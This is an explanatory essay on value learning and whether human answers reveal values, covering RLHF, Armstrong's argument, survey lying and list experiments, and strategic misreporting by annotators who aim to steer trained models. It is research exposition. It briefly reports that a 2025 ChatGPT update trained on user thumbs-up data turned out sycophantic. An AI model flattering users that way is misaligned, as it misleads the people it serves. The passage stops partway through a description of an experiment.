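# Whether asking people reveals their values when they lie, mislead or are inconsistent

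## Learning values by asking, and the argument against it

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Part of it, value learning, treats human values as something a machine can learn from data. The most direct way to get that data is to ask people what they value and train the system on their answers. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that people lie, mislead, have biases and contradict themselves, and that building a filter for these faults would require more human answers. Psychologists and survey researchers had already studied these faults for decades. But using the answers to guide a machine was new, and the machine might act on them in situations that none of the respondents had in mind.

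### Why ask at all

The alternative is to write the values down. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. By values they mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, not just general goals such as happiness or loyalty. One difficulty is that values are hard to separate from facts. A rule that mentions gender needs software that can recognise gender, and Irving and Askell cite a test by Buolamwini and Gebru in which several commercial classifiers had error rates of 1% for white men and up to 34% for black women. Another difficulty is that people often judge a case correctly but cannot state the rule they used. Values also vary between cultures, legal systems and situations, which is a problem for models that learn values too.

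Still, people who cannot state a rule can often judge a case, so Irving and Askell propose collecting judgements. Developers ask people a very large number of questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI system to do well according to that model. The system learns to propose actions as well as to judge them. The questions have to change as the system learns, because the model will be accurate only where it has relevant answers to generalise from. Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers can also train on books and web pages. Ideally, these supply only information about the world, and the human answers separate the good patterns from the bad. By 2019, researchers had made this approach work for Atari games, simple robotics tasks and small simulated worlds.

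The best-known way to learn values by asking is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company pays or asks people, called annotators, to rate or compare AI outputs. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and training then pushes the AI system towards outputs that the second model scores highly.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the right behaviour for itself. Intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test. But it does not settle which trade-offs to make between values when reasonable people disagree, so that information has to come from people somehow.

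In 2026 the leading laboratories still learn about people's values partly from ratings. Paid workers do "preference selection" for Anthropic, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training materials, as does Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the wider Gemini 3 Pro family. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, in an update that turned out sycophantic. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together caused the problem. Laboratories also use written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company trains towards that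 description. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, to which it reports that dozens of employees have directly contributed text. Laboratories consult the public too, so far mainly to revise or inform such documents. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. Anthropic has held talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform the constitution, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans on their hopes and fears about AI, though it presents the results as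 public input and not as training data.

A written principle is also a human answer, though it is longer and more considered than a click and comes from far fewer people. So an argument against learning values from answers applies, at least in part, to written principles too.

### The condition, and four reasons it fails

According to Irving and Askell, the only uncertainties in their proposal would be about the machine learning if people reliably and accurately answered every question about their values. If the machine learning worked, the model would improve as answers came in and broaden to cover the decisions the system has to make. They do not think people answer that reliably and accurately, and they give four reasons.

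Asking people directly can fail to reveal their values because their answers are biased. They mostly give fast, heuristic judgements, and they favour their own group. Some questions also require knowledge that the person lacks. To say whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, one may need to know both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, demand more thinking than anyone can do in the time available. Finally, the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be right in one community and not in another. An experimenter could find the local standard by asking earlier players what a trustee *should* return, but not by asking them what most trustees *do* return.

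Seemingly harmless wording can change people's answers. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short announcement of the same paper, mentions that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally". It also mentions that people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

All four reasons describe ways in which a willing and truthful person can fail to give the right answer, and none of them involves dishonesty. Someone who is honestly mistaken may well do better with more time, more information or a good argument (Irving and Askell's favoured method has two AI systems debate before a human judge). There is no particular reason to expect these remedies to help with someone who knows the answer and would rather not give it.

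### What an answer measures

*Value* has a narrower meaning in this dispute than in everyday speech. It is something a person cares about for its own sake, or would stand by on reflection. For example, a man who buys eggs every week might care whether the hens suffer, apart from how the eggs taste. The dispute is partly about whether he had that value before anyone asked him.

A *preference* is narrower. It is one person's ranking of one option above another at one time. On Saturday the man ranks the free-range box above the cheaper box from caged hens. The day before payday he may reverse that ranking without caring any less about hens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment researchers too often use preferences as a stand-in for values, when people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A complete table of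 the man's rankings at every price would predict his shopping very well, but it would not show that cruelty is what bothers him.

If a shopper tells an interviewer that he prefers free-range eggs, that is a *stated preference*. A *revealed preference* is what his choices suggest he prefers, assuming those choices serve his aims. Suppose he buys eggs from caged hens. He may care less about free-range than he told the interviewer, or he may have misread the label or had only three euros on him. The receipt would be the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

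In measurement theory, a question is *reliable* to the degree that repeated asking gets the same answer, and *valid* to the degree that the answers measure the value it is meant to measure. If the man says "free-range" in January, March and June, the question is reliable. But he may say it each time because he wants the interviewer to think him kind. His answers then measure his concern for his reputation, and repeating the question won't reveal this.

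The difference shows up in the mathematics of training. Systems that learn from comparisons commonly assume what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as Boltzmann rationality: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility to that person and β is a number for how closely choice follows utility. With two options A and B, this becomes

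P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the better option. If free-range eggs are worth one unit more to the man and β is 1, he will name them about 73% of the time, and the other 27% are slips. These slips do little harm because they average out over enough questions. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's real departures from the best choice are systematic. The framing of a choice, a number heard just beforehand, or the wish to look kind pushes people in a predictable direction. If the man overstates his concern by the same amount every time, more answers will only narrow the learned model's estimate around the wrong figure.

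### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong made the case in informal prose, starting from the suggestion that one might simply ask people about their values and their rationality. As numbered premises it goes like this:

1. Answers can teach a machine a person's values only to the extent that they track those values.
2. People sometimes lie about their values, mislead, or hold back part of the truth.
3. Sincere answers are biased and inconsistent.
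4. Any filter for these faults consists of further human answers.
5. So answers alone do not fix what a person's values are.

The first premise, which requires validity, is hard to dispute, though validity comes in degrees.

The second premise is about *misreports*, which are answers that differ from what the speaker believes about their own values, whatever the motive. The man misreports if he claims to care deeply about hens and knows that he does not. He can also mislead without saying anything false, by describing the one week in which he bought free-range eggs, or by leaving out that he would not pay ten cents extra for them. The third premise covers the man who believes everything he says but would have answered differently if the question had been asked in a different form. A change of answer is not always a fault, since it is sensible to want cheaper eggs before payday. It counts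 against him only if the two situations do not differ in any way that matters, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

This brings in the distinctive fourth premise. An engineer's natural response to lying is to train a detector on examples of lies, which people have to label. If the man labels his own statements, we need a reason to trust his labels more than the statements themselves. If other people label them, their biases become the standard for judging his.

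A similar problem arose in OpenAI's public consultation, which wasn't looking for lies. To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, the company had a reasoning model produce the rankings that the Spec implied. That model had been trained on data related to human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The researchers then inferred general rules from participants' comments on particular cases. They wrote that they would have had to go back and ask the participants whether the rules matched what they had meant.

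Armstrong has a separate argument against a filter that uses behaviour, such as the man's receipts, instead of more answers. He represents a person as a reward function (the values) and a planner (the rationality and biases that turn values into behaviour), and points out that many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The fifth line admits two readings, and most replies to Armstrong meet only one of them.

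On the weak reading, answers are imperfect evidence of a person's values. The first three premises are enough to establish this, and hardly anyone denies it. Irving and Askell, who favor asking people about their values, wrote their paper largely because they accept it. Imperfect evidence can still be good evidence, so the useful questions are how large the errors are, which direction they go, and whether better methods can shrink them. Researchers can respond to the weak conclusion with anonymous surveys, more careful wording and statistical models of error.

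Irving and Askell suggest that an aligned system need not know the answer to everything. When it recognises that it is uncertain, it can choose an action that is acceptable however the uncertainty turns out, or do nothing and let people deliberate further. They concede that this is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. A more serious limit is that the system has to recognise its uncertainty. Disagreement between people shows up in the data, but if nearly everyone slightly misrepresents their views in the same direction, the answers will look like consensus.

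The strong reading, on which no set of answers can serve as the *definition* of a person's values, needs the fourth premise. Suppose two teams each define the egg buyer's values as the output of a model fitted to all his statements, weighted by further statements about which ones to believe. The teams choose different weights. One team's model describes a man who would pay double to spare the hens, and the other's describes a man who likes people to think well of him. Each team is right by its own definition. To say that one team is mistaken, we must appeal to something besides the answers, since both teams have already used those.

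Armstrong's own view was milder than the bluntest form of the strong conclusion. Armstrong thought a definition along these lines would not be useless, but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. It lacked a *normative assumption*, an assumption that nobody can derive from observation and that picks one reading of a person's values over others that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong also granted that everything people train an AI on is, in a sense, a human answer. So even if the strong conclusion is right, asking is not pointless, but somebody has to choose what to add to the answers before they determine anything.

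A better survey method might get the man to admit that he buys caged eggs, which would reduce the error described in the weak conclusion. It would not settle whether his purchases or his stated concern should count as his values. A theory that settled that question would answer the strong conclusion, even if he kept lying to the interviewer.

Irving and Askell divide the alignment problem into three tasks: finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data that fits the definition, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. The strong conclusion is a problem for the first task and the weak one for the second. They tentatively define a person's values as the answers that person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The definition is a reply to the strong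 conclusion because it sets a standard by which actual answers can be wrong. But nobody can collect these ideal answers, and the people who would have to approximate them lie, forget and change their minds.

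## Lying and misleading to avoid disapproval or punishment

The second premise of Armstrong's argument in the 2017 post *Normative assumptions* is that people sometimes lie, mislead or hold back part of the truth about what they value. The post gives the example of someone who says "I am not racist" and then adds that the previous statement was true. Prejudice is a useful test case because survey researchers have long expected people to lie about it and have looked hard for evidence that they do.

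### Ways to avoid an honest answer

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether she would be upset if a black family moved in next door, and she knows she would be.

She can lie and say no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying is telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement itself can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to send his guards to the wrong place and accidentally names the right one, but he has still lied. So even a perfect lie detector would only reveal what the woman believes about herself, which could be wrong.

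She can also mislead by replying that she has worked happily with black colleagues for twenty years. If this is true, she has not lied on the traditional definition. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, which means actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression.

She can also decline to answer. On the traditional definition this is not lying either, because she has made no statement, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites writers who count withholding information with intent to deceive as a lie. If she has a view but says "don't know", she is strictly speaking lying, but her answer will count as missing in the survey file.

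How much the interviewer can learn afterwards depends on the kind of evasion. If the interviewer finds out that her "no" was a lie, the true answer must be "yes". Her remark about her colleagues was true, so the interviewer can only discard the conclusion it invited, which leaves no answer to the question, just a hint that she preferred to avoid it. If she refuses to answer, there is no statement to reverse, so an analyst has to guess her view from what other people said, or drop her from the sample and let the people who did answer stand in for her.

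### When people have a reason to misreport

Survey researchers call the tendency to give answers that make one look good *social desirability bias*. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias", since people may also be trying to avoid a fine, a prison sentence or a beating. They define this bias as δ = π − π\*, where π is the share of respondents who report an attitude or action and π\* is the true share. If 40% of a town would be upset by black neighbours and a quarter of them deny it, 30% report it and δ is −10 percentage points.

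They argue that this bias arises only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have somebody in mind while answering, such as the interviewer, a spouse within earshot or the police. The respondent must also believe that this person or group could learn or guess the answer, that they prefer a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences. The same question can therefore be sensitive for one respondent but not for another. For example, people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Respondents can also have themselves in mind, and may not want to admit the truth even privately. In that case the misreport may be unconscious, and so not a lie.

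The conditions can be applied to the people who train AI systems. An annotator comparing two answers about immigration, who knows that the employer can read every rating, might well meet all four. Someone choosing between two recipes probably meets none. (People also misreport to steer an outcome, which doesn't require them to fear anyone.)

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when many people misreport their preferences at once. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A person's *public preference* is the one they convey to others, and their *private preference* is the one they would express without social pressure. *Preference falsification* is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

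Seven of ten colleagues might privately dislike a new rule but praise it to avoid trouble, because each assumes the others like it. Each then hears the other nine praise the rule, concludes that hardly anyone shares their doubts, and has even more reason to keep quiet. Psychologists call this shared misjudgement pluralistic ignorance. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. People had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled one another about whether an uprising could succeed. Blair and colleagues mention some accounts in which small protests in Leipzig then showed East Germans how many others felt the same way.

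Asking more people does not correct the errors here, because each person is responding to what the others said and the errors are all in the same direction. Publishing the result could make the problem worse, because an eleventh colleague who reads that all ten support the rule has more reason to support it too. An AI system trained on their answers might give the colleague the same impression.

### How a list experiment works

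Someone who is sure that nobody can work out their answer has less reason to misreport it. Political scientists most often try to create this assurance with a *list experiment*. (Randomised response, an older method, hides answers behind chance instead.)

Suppose researchers divide ten residents at random into two groups of five. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I own a bicycle", "I read a newspaper most days" and "I have lived here for ten years". Each person says how many are true of them, but not which ones. Their counts are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.4. The second group sees the same statements plus a fourth, "I would be upset if a black family moved in next door". Their counts are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.8. Because the groups were chosen at random, the harmless statements should apply about equally to both. The researchers therefore attribute the extra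 0.4 to the fourth statement and estimate that 40% of residents would be upset. If only 20% say so when asked directly, the estimated bias is 20 − 40 = −20 percentage points.

The method works only if people in the second group count the sensitive statement when it is true of them, and if its presence doesn't change how they count the others. It also doesn't protect the privacy of anyone who answers "four", because that answer reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. Nor does it help when people are hiding the truth from themselves.

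It is also very imprecise. With N respondents split equally, Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[π\*(1 − π\*) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1),

where V is the variance of the harmless count and C is its covariance with the sensitive answer. With a true share of one half and typical values for V and C (0.75 and 0.025), the bracket comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.1. So nearly all the noise comes from the statements that nobody is interested in. In a survey of 2,000 people the standard error is about 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question, and matching the direct question's precision would take 28,000 people. With 1,000 respondents, according to the published *Errata* to the paper, a list experiment gives the better estimate only if the bias exceeds 5.6 points.

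A survey in Kenya after the 2007 election used both a list and a direct question. The two gave similar results when the extra statement was about receiving money from a party or politician, but the list estimate was clearly higher when the statement was about having voted for someone because of the money. Kenyans seem to have been willing to say that they took the money, but much less willing to say that it influenced their vote.

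### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment up to the end of 2017. They found 487, and analysed the 264 that also included a direct question and where researchers had predicted whether people would over-report or under-report. The table gives the average difference between the direct answer and the list estimate. A positive number means more people reported the attitude or action when asked directly.

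| Topic | Predicted misreporting | Average gap (points) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Under | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Over | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Under | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Under | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice based on sexual orientation | Under | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Prejudice based on sexual orientation | Over | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
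| Support for authoritarian regimes | Under | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| All topics | Under | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Over | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

The racial prejudice figure surprised the researchers because it is slightly positive, when it should be clearly negative if people were hiding racist views. One 1994 study in the set found about ten points of underreporting on questions of racial policy, but about ten points of overreporting on topics such as interracial dating and a black family moving in next door. Blair and colleagues suggest that either the list failed to make people feel safe or people really do hold the views they report.

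The average bias could also be near zero because some respondents conceal a prejudice while others exaggerate one to fit in with their friends. And the method often misses biases of moderate size. The researchers calculate that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that asking directly would probably have come closer to the truth. They cautiously conclude that the evidence rules out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics, but not biases of five points.

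### Support for Putin

The largest gap in the table concerns authoritarian governments, where a wrong answer can have much worse consequences than embarrassment. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to find out whether Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were real. In January, respondents who saw a list of three other politicians supported an average of 1.11 of them. With Putin added to the list, the average was 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The researchers concluded that his ratings were largely genuine.

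When they repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, the gap had grown. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that the list estimates in 2020 and 2021 were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. In February 2021, for example, 63% said they supported Putin, but the list estimate was 40%. Repression had increased by then (the state had arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in January), so fear seemed an obvious explanation.

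But the researchers also ran the experiment with politicians Russians had no clear reason to lie about. In March 2021, 56% said they supported Fidel Castro when asked directly, while the list implied 34%. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61% and 39%. Few Russians can have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro. More likely, people undercount when a list gets longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation. Support for Navalny, which was dangerous to admit, was about the same by both methods. If his list figures were deflated too, his true support was higher than people said. Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out that some people lied about supporting him.

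Artificial deflation could also distort the larger review's results. If lists generally produce low counts, some of the 14-point exaggeration of support for authoritarian regimes may come from the method. The same error would also raise the prejudice figures, where it could cancel out real underreporting by people who denied their prejudice when asked directly. Researchers can check for this by including an item that nobody would lie about, as Frye and colleagues recommend.

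### Checking answers against records

Some survey answers can be checked against records. In the first US National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. This gap could exist even if nobody misreported, because people who agree to be interviewed may also be more likely to vote. But later researchers matched individual respondents to voter files, and Blair and colleagues report that the most recent of these studies found that misreporting explained a major part of the gap.

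Voting records can't show why people misreported whether they voted. Some may have been ashamed of not voting, while others may have been remembering an earlier election. Because the list experiments on turnout gave such an uncertain result, Blair and colleagues think embarrassment accounts for at most a small part of the error. This seems too confident, because their central estimate of seven points would be about half of the 10 to 15 points by which they say surveys overstate turnout.

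People may also avoid disapproval by withholding an answer. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, examined a 1992 survey question on whether the US government should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools. Of those who gave an opinion, 49.4% said yes, but 35.3% of the sample gave none. Berinsky fitted one equation for whether a person answered and another for what they answered, and let the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. The correlation was 0.75, meaning that people who were more willing to answer than their age, education, politics and other characteristics would predict were also more likely to support integration. Many of those who gave no opinion were therefore probably opponents. Correcting for this lowered estimated support to 35.9%. Berinsky notes that opponents need not have been racist. They may have had other objections and worried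 about how these would sound.

Nobody can look up the true figure for school integration, so Berinsky tried the same correction on the 1989 election for mayor of New York. Polls taken just before the vote put David Dinkins, who was black, far ahead of Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, but Dinkins won only narrowly. Without the correction, the model predicted that Dinkins would get 55.3% of the two-party vote. With it, the prediction was 51.8%, and he actually got 51.2%. That is impressive, though it is only one election. The correction also works only for the group, and doesn't show what any particular silent respondent thought.

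### Are most answers honest?

One reply to Armstrong is that people tell the truth most of the time, and the review by Blair and colleagues gives this some support. It included only questions on which researchers expected misreporting, yet most of the average gaps were below ten points. The gaps should be smaller on everyday questions, where nobody cares what the answer is.

A survey can have a small bias across its whole sample even when many of the people with something to hide answer dishonestly. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. If 4% of a sample use drugs and half of them deny it, the survey's estimate is only two percentage points too low, because most people in the sample have nothing to hide. A system trying to learn the values of one drug user would do much worse.

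People may endorse a political rumour in a survey to express dislike of a politician, without believing the rumour. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, ran several experiments designed to discourage such answers, including on Republicans who said that Barack Obama was a Muslim. He concluded that this kind of insincerity was limited.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats were more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. When the researchers offered small payments for correct answers and for answering "don't know", the gap between the parties shrank sharply. So at least some people had been giving answers that favored their party instead of saying what they believed.

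### Values have no official record

Paying people for correct answers works only if researchers know which answers are correct. They can check official records to see whether someone voted, but they have no similar way to check whether someone values equality. When they suspect people of lying about their values, they have to compare answers given in more and less private conditions, and assume that the more private answers are closer to the truth.

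In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong noted that people often seem able to tell from a grimace or a hesitation when someone is pretending to have a value. So one could train an AI system to recognise lies about facts, where the truth can be checked, and then run it on statements about values. Armstrong stated that this requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. One reader objected that most people who claim values they plainly lack are not lying, because they believe, for example, that they are kind and love animals, and fail to notice what they do that suggests otherwise.

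People's private answers may not reveal their values. Kuran defined a private preference as what a person *would express* without social pressure, so it is still an answer, given under different conditions. Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she would welcome a black family next door, but admits in an anonymous survey that she would be upset. Researchers using a list experiment would treat her public answer as biased, and it probably is biased as a report of how she would feel. But she may be ashamed of that feeling and wish she didn't have it. If her values are what she would stand by on reflection, the answer she gave her colleagues could be closer to them.

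## Answering so as to influence the AI

Privacy helps people answer honestly when they fear what others will think of them. But when their answers decide what an AI system will do, people may still gain by exaggerating, even if they feel no shame or fear.

### Averages and medians

Suppose five people share an AI assistant and are asked how bluntly it should point out their mistakes, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100. They want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90. The system uses the average of their answers, so if they are all honest, it chooses 46. The person who wants 50 can get it by reporting 70 instead, which raises the total from 230 to 250 and the average to 50.

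The others can do the same. If they all keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain from another change, the three who want the lowest settings report 0, the other two report 100, and the average is 40. That is not far from the setting that honest reports would give. But anyone who read the reports as statements of value would think that three people wanted no criticism and two wanted as much as possible, when none of the five wants either.

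Suppose the system instead takes the median, the middle report. With honest answers the median is 40, and it stays at 40 if the person who wants 50 reports 70. That person can change it only by reporting less than 40, which would move the setting further from 50. Similarly, people who want less than 40 can only push the setting up, and the person who wants 40 already has it. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median is strategyproof here because each person has one best point and likes settings less the further they are from it.

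Without that condition, people can again gain by lying. If the person who wants 50 would rather have 30 than 40, they can report 0 and lower the median to 30.

Many choices do not lie on a line. For example, annotators comparing three answers to a question about abortion might rank them in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that take a ranking from each person and pick one option without using chance. If people may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, then either the same person always gets the option they rank highest among those that can win, or in some situation somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem does not imply that people can often gain by lying, or that they could tell when they would.

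Standard RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when annotators differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, training implicitly combines their preferences like a Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets eight points and B gets seven. If the two who prefer B keep it first but falsely rank A last, A drops to six points and B wins.

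### One annotator against many

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much damage such lies can do. In their model, each of k annotators has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of a response:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩,

where φ lists how much of each feature response a to prompt s has, and θ lists the weights that this annotator gives to the features. Each annotator compares n fixed pairs of responses. An honest annotator's choices follow the true θ, with the same kind of random slips as in the Boltzmann formula. A strategic annotator picks a false θ and answers throughout as a person with those weights would. What the strategic annotator cares about is how the trained system behaves. The goal of training is to maximise the annotators' average reward, or welfare.

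Even though a click contains no number, how consistently an annotator clicks on one option shows how strongly they prefer it. The egg buyer who named free-range eggs 73% of the time would name them 95% of the time if he valued them three units more than the alternative, instead of one. So an annotator can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than their real preference would make them.

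One of the paper's examples has two annotators and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores ½ on both features, and response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to ½ and B wins, since its total is still ¾. The first annotator's reward then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

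Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result of an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction with eleven annotators, ten care mildly about accuracy, each with a weight of 1 out of a possible 10, and the eleventh cares only about humour. One available response is accurate but has no humour or emoji. The other has a trace of humour and many emoji, which nobody cares about. The eleventh annotator claims to care about emoji with a weight of 10, which just outweighs the other ten annotators, so the system learns to give the second response. Total welfare falls from about 10 to almost nothing, and the liar gains only the trace of humour.

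The researchers built this example as a worst case, and one more honest annotator who cared about accuracy as much as the other ten would defeat the lie. Still, it shows that having many honest annotators offers little protection if their preferences are mild and the method lets one person claim a strong one.

Insisting on a strategyproof method has a drawback too. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best attainable welfare. They prove this by turning each election into a training problem, so that a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, and then applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

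Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all rank the same compromise second and value it at nearly 1. Choosing the compromise gives a total value of nearly 10, while following one annotator, whether fixed or picked at random, gives about 1. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, showing that the only strategyproof ones are lotteries over rules that either follow a fixed person or choose between two fixed options. If there are enough possible responses, the fixed pairs will hardly ever include the compromise. A method that added up the ratings would find it if everyone was honest.

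### A median for every feature

To avoid this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the system can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, whatever the levels of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box. The best behaviour then pushes every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every one with a negative weight to its minimum. Each feature becomes a separate question with two possible answers, and exaggerating no longer helps.

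A method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs first finds the weights that make each annotator's choices most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and draws a region of uncertainty around each estimate. For every way of choosing one set of weights from each annotator's region, it takes the median weight for each feature. It then scores each behaviour using whichever of these medians are least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the highest score.

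If the method knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a small error can turn a slightly positive median negative, and this leaves some room for profitable lies. With probability at least 1 − δ, what annotator i can gain by misreporting is at most a constant times

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features. The factor κᵢ is small when the annotator's comparisons cover every behaviour that the system might end up with. That is a heavier demand than usual, since guarantees for RLHF normally require good data only about the best behaviour. A lie could steer the system anywhere, so the data have to cover everywhere.

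The shortfall in welfare has two parts. If k annotators each make n comparisons, one part shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as annotators join, while the other grows in proportion to k/√n. When the number of annotators doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The box assumption is hard to believe for language models, because thorough answers are usually longer and no amount of training will produce maximum thoroughness at minimum length. The method also requires rewards to be linear in features that the developers already know. The proof that the method approaches the best behaviour relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the group grows, but this need not happen in a lopsided group. If there were a thousand copies of each of the five people with the dial, the average would still be 46 and the median 40. If six people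 in ten mildly dislike a feature and the other four need it badly, the median method removes it, however many people take part.

### Voting question by question

In a follow-up from August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy clicks and study which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof. A procedure is strategyproof if and only if each person's menu of outcomes depends only on other people's reports, and the procedure gives that person their favourite outcome from that menu.

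The dial fits this description. When the other four people report 20, 30, 40 and 90, the fifth can move the median anywhere from 30 to 40. If she wants 50, she likes 40 best on that menu, and she gets it by reporting 50 truthfully. If the dial is set to the average instead, the menu runs from 36 to 56. It includes 50, but reporting 50 honestly gives 46.

The main practical proposal is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two responses that the system will face, and to count only which response each person prefers. Nobody can then gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because each vote has only two options. But the proposal assumes that the benefit a person gets from the system is the sum of the benefits from its separate choices. It also ignores differences in how much people care, so a nearly indifferent majority outvotes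 a minority that cares a great deal.

A strategyproof rule does not restrain whoever runs the survey either. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used judgements people had actually given about whether chatbot responses were safe, and simulated an organiser who decides which people judge which responses. The organiser knew how people had judged earlier responses but not the current ones, and kept everyone's workload and the gender balance of each panel fixed. In one split of the data, a model trained on judgements from panels chosen to produce "unsafe" verdicts flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, against 16% with panels chosen without looking at past judgements. In another split, the figures were 5% and 0%.

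### Bargaining while an AI learns

These results concern what people could gain by misreporting. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have run a series of experiments on whether people actually change their answers when a machine is learning from them.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from a person. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one round picked at random, so rejecting $3 could cost them 15 cents at most. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later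 session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round.

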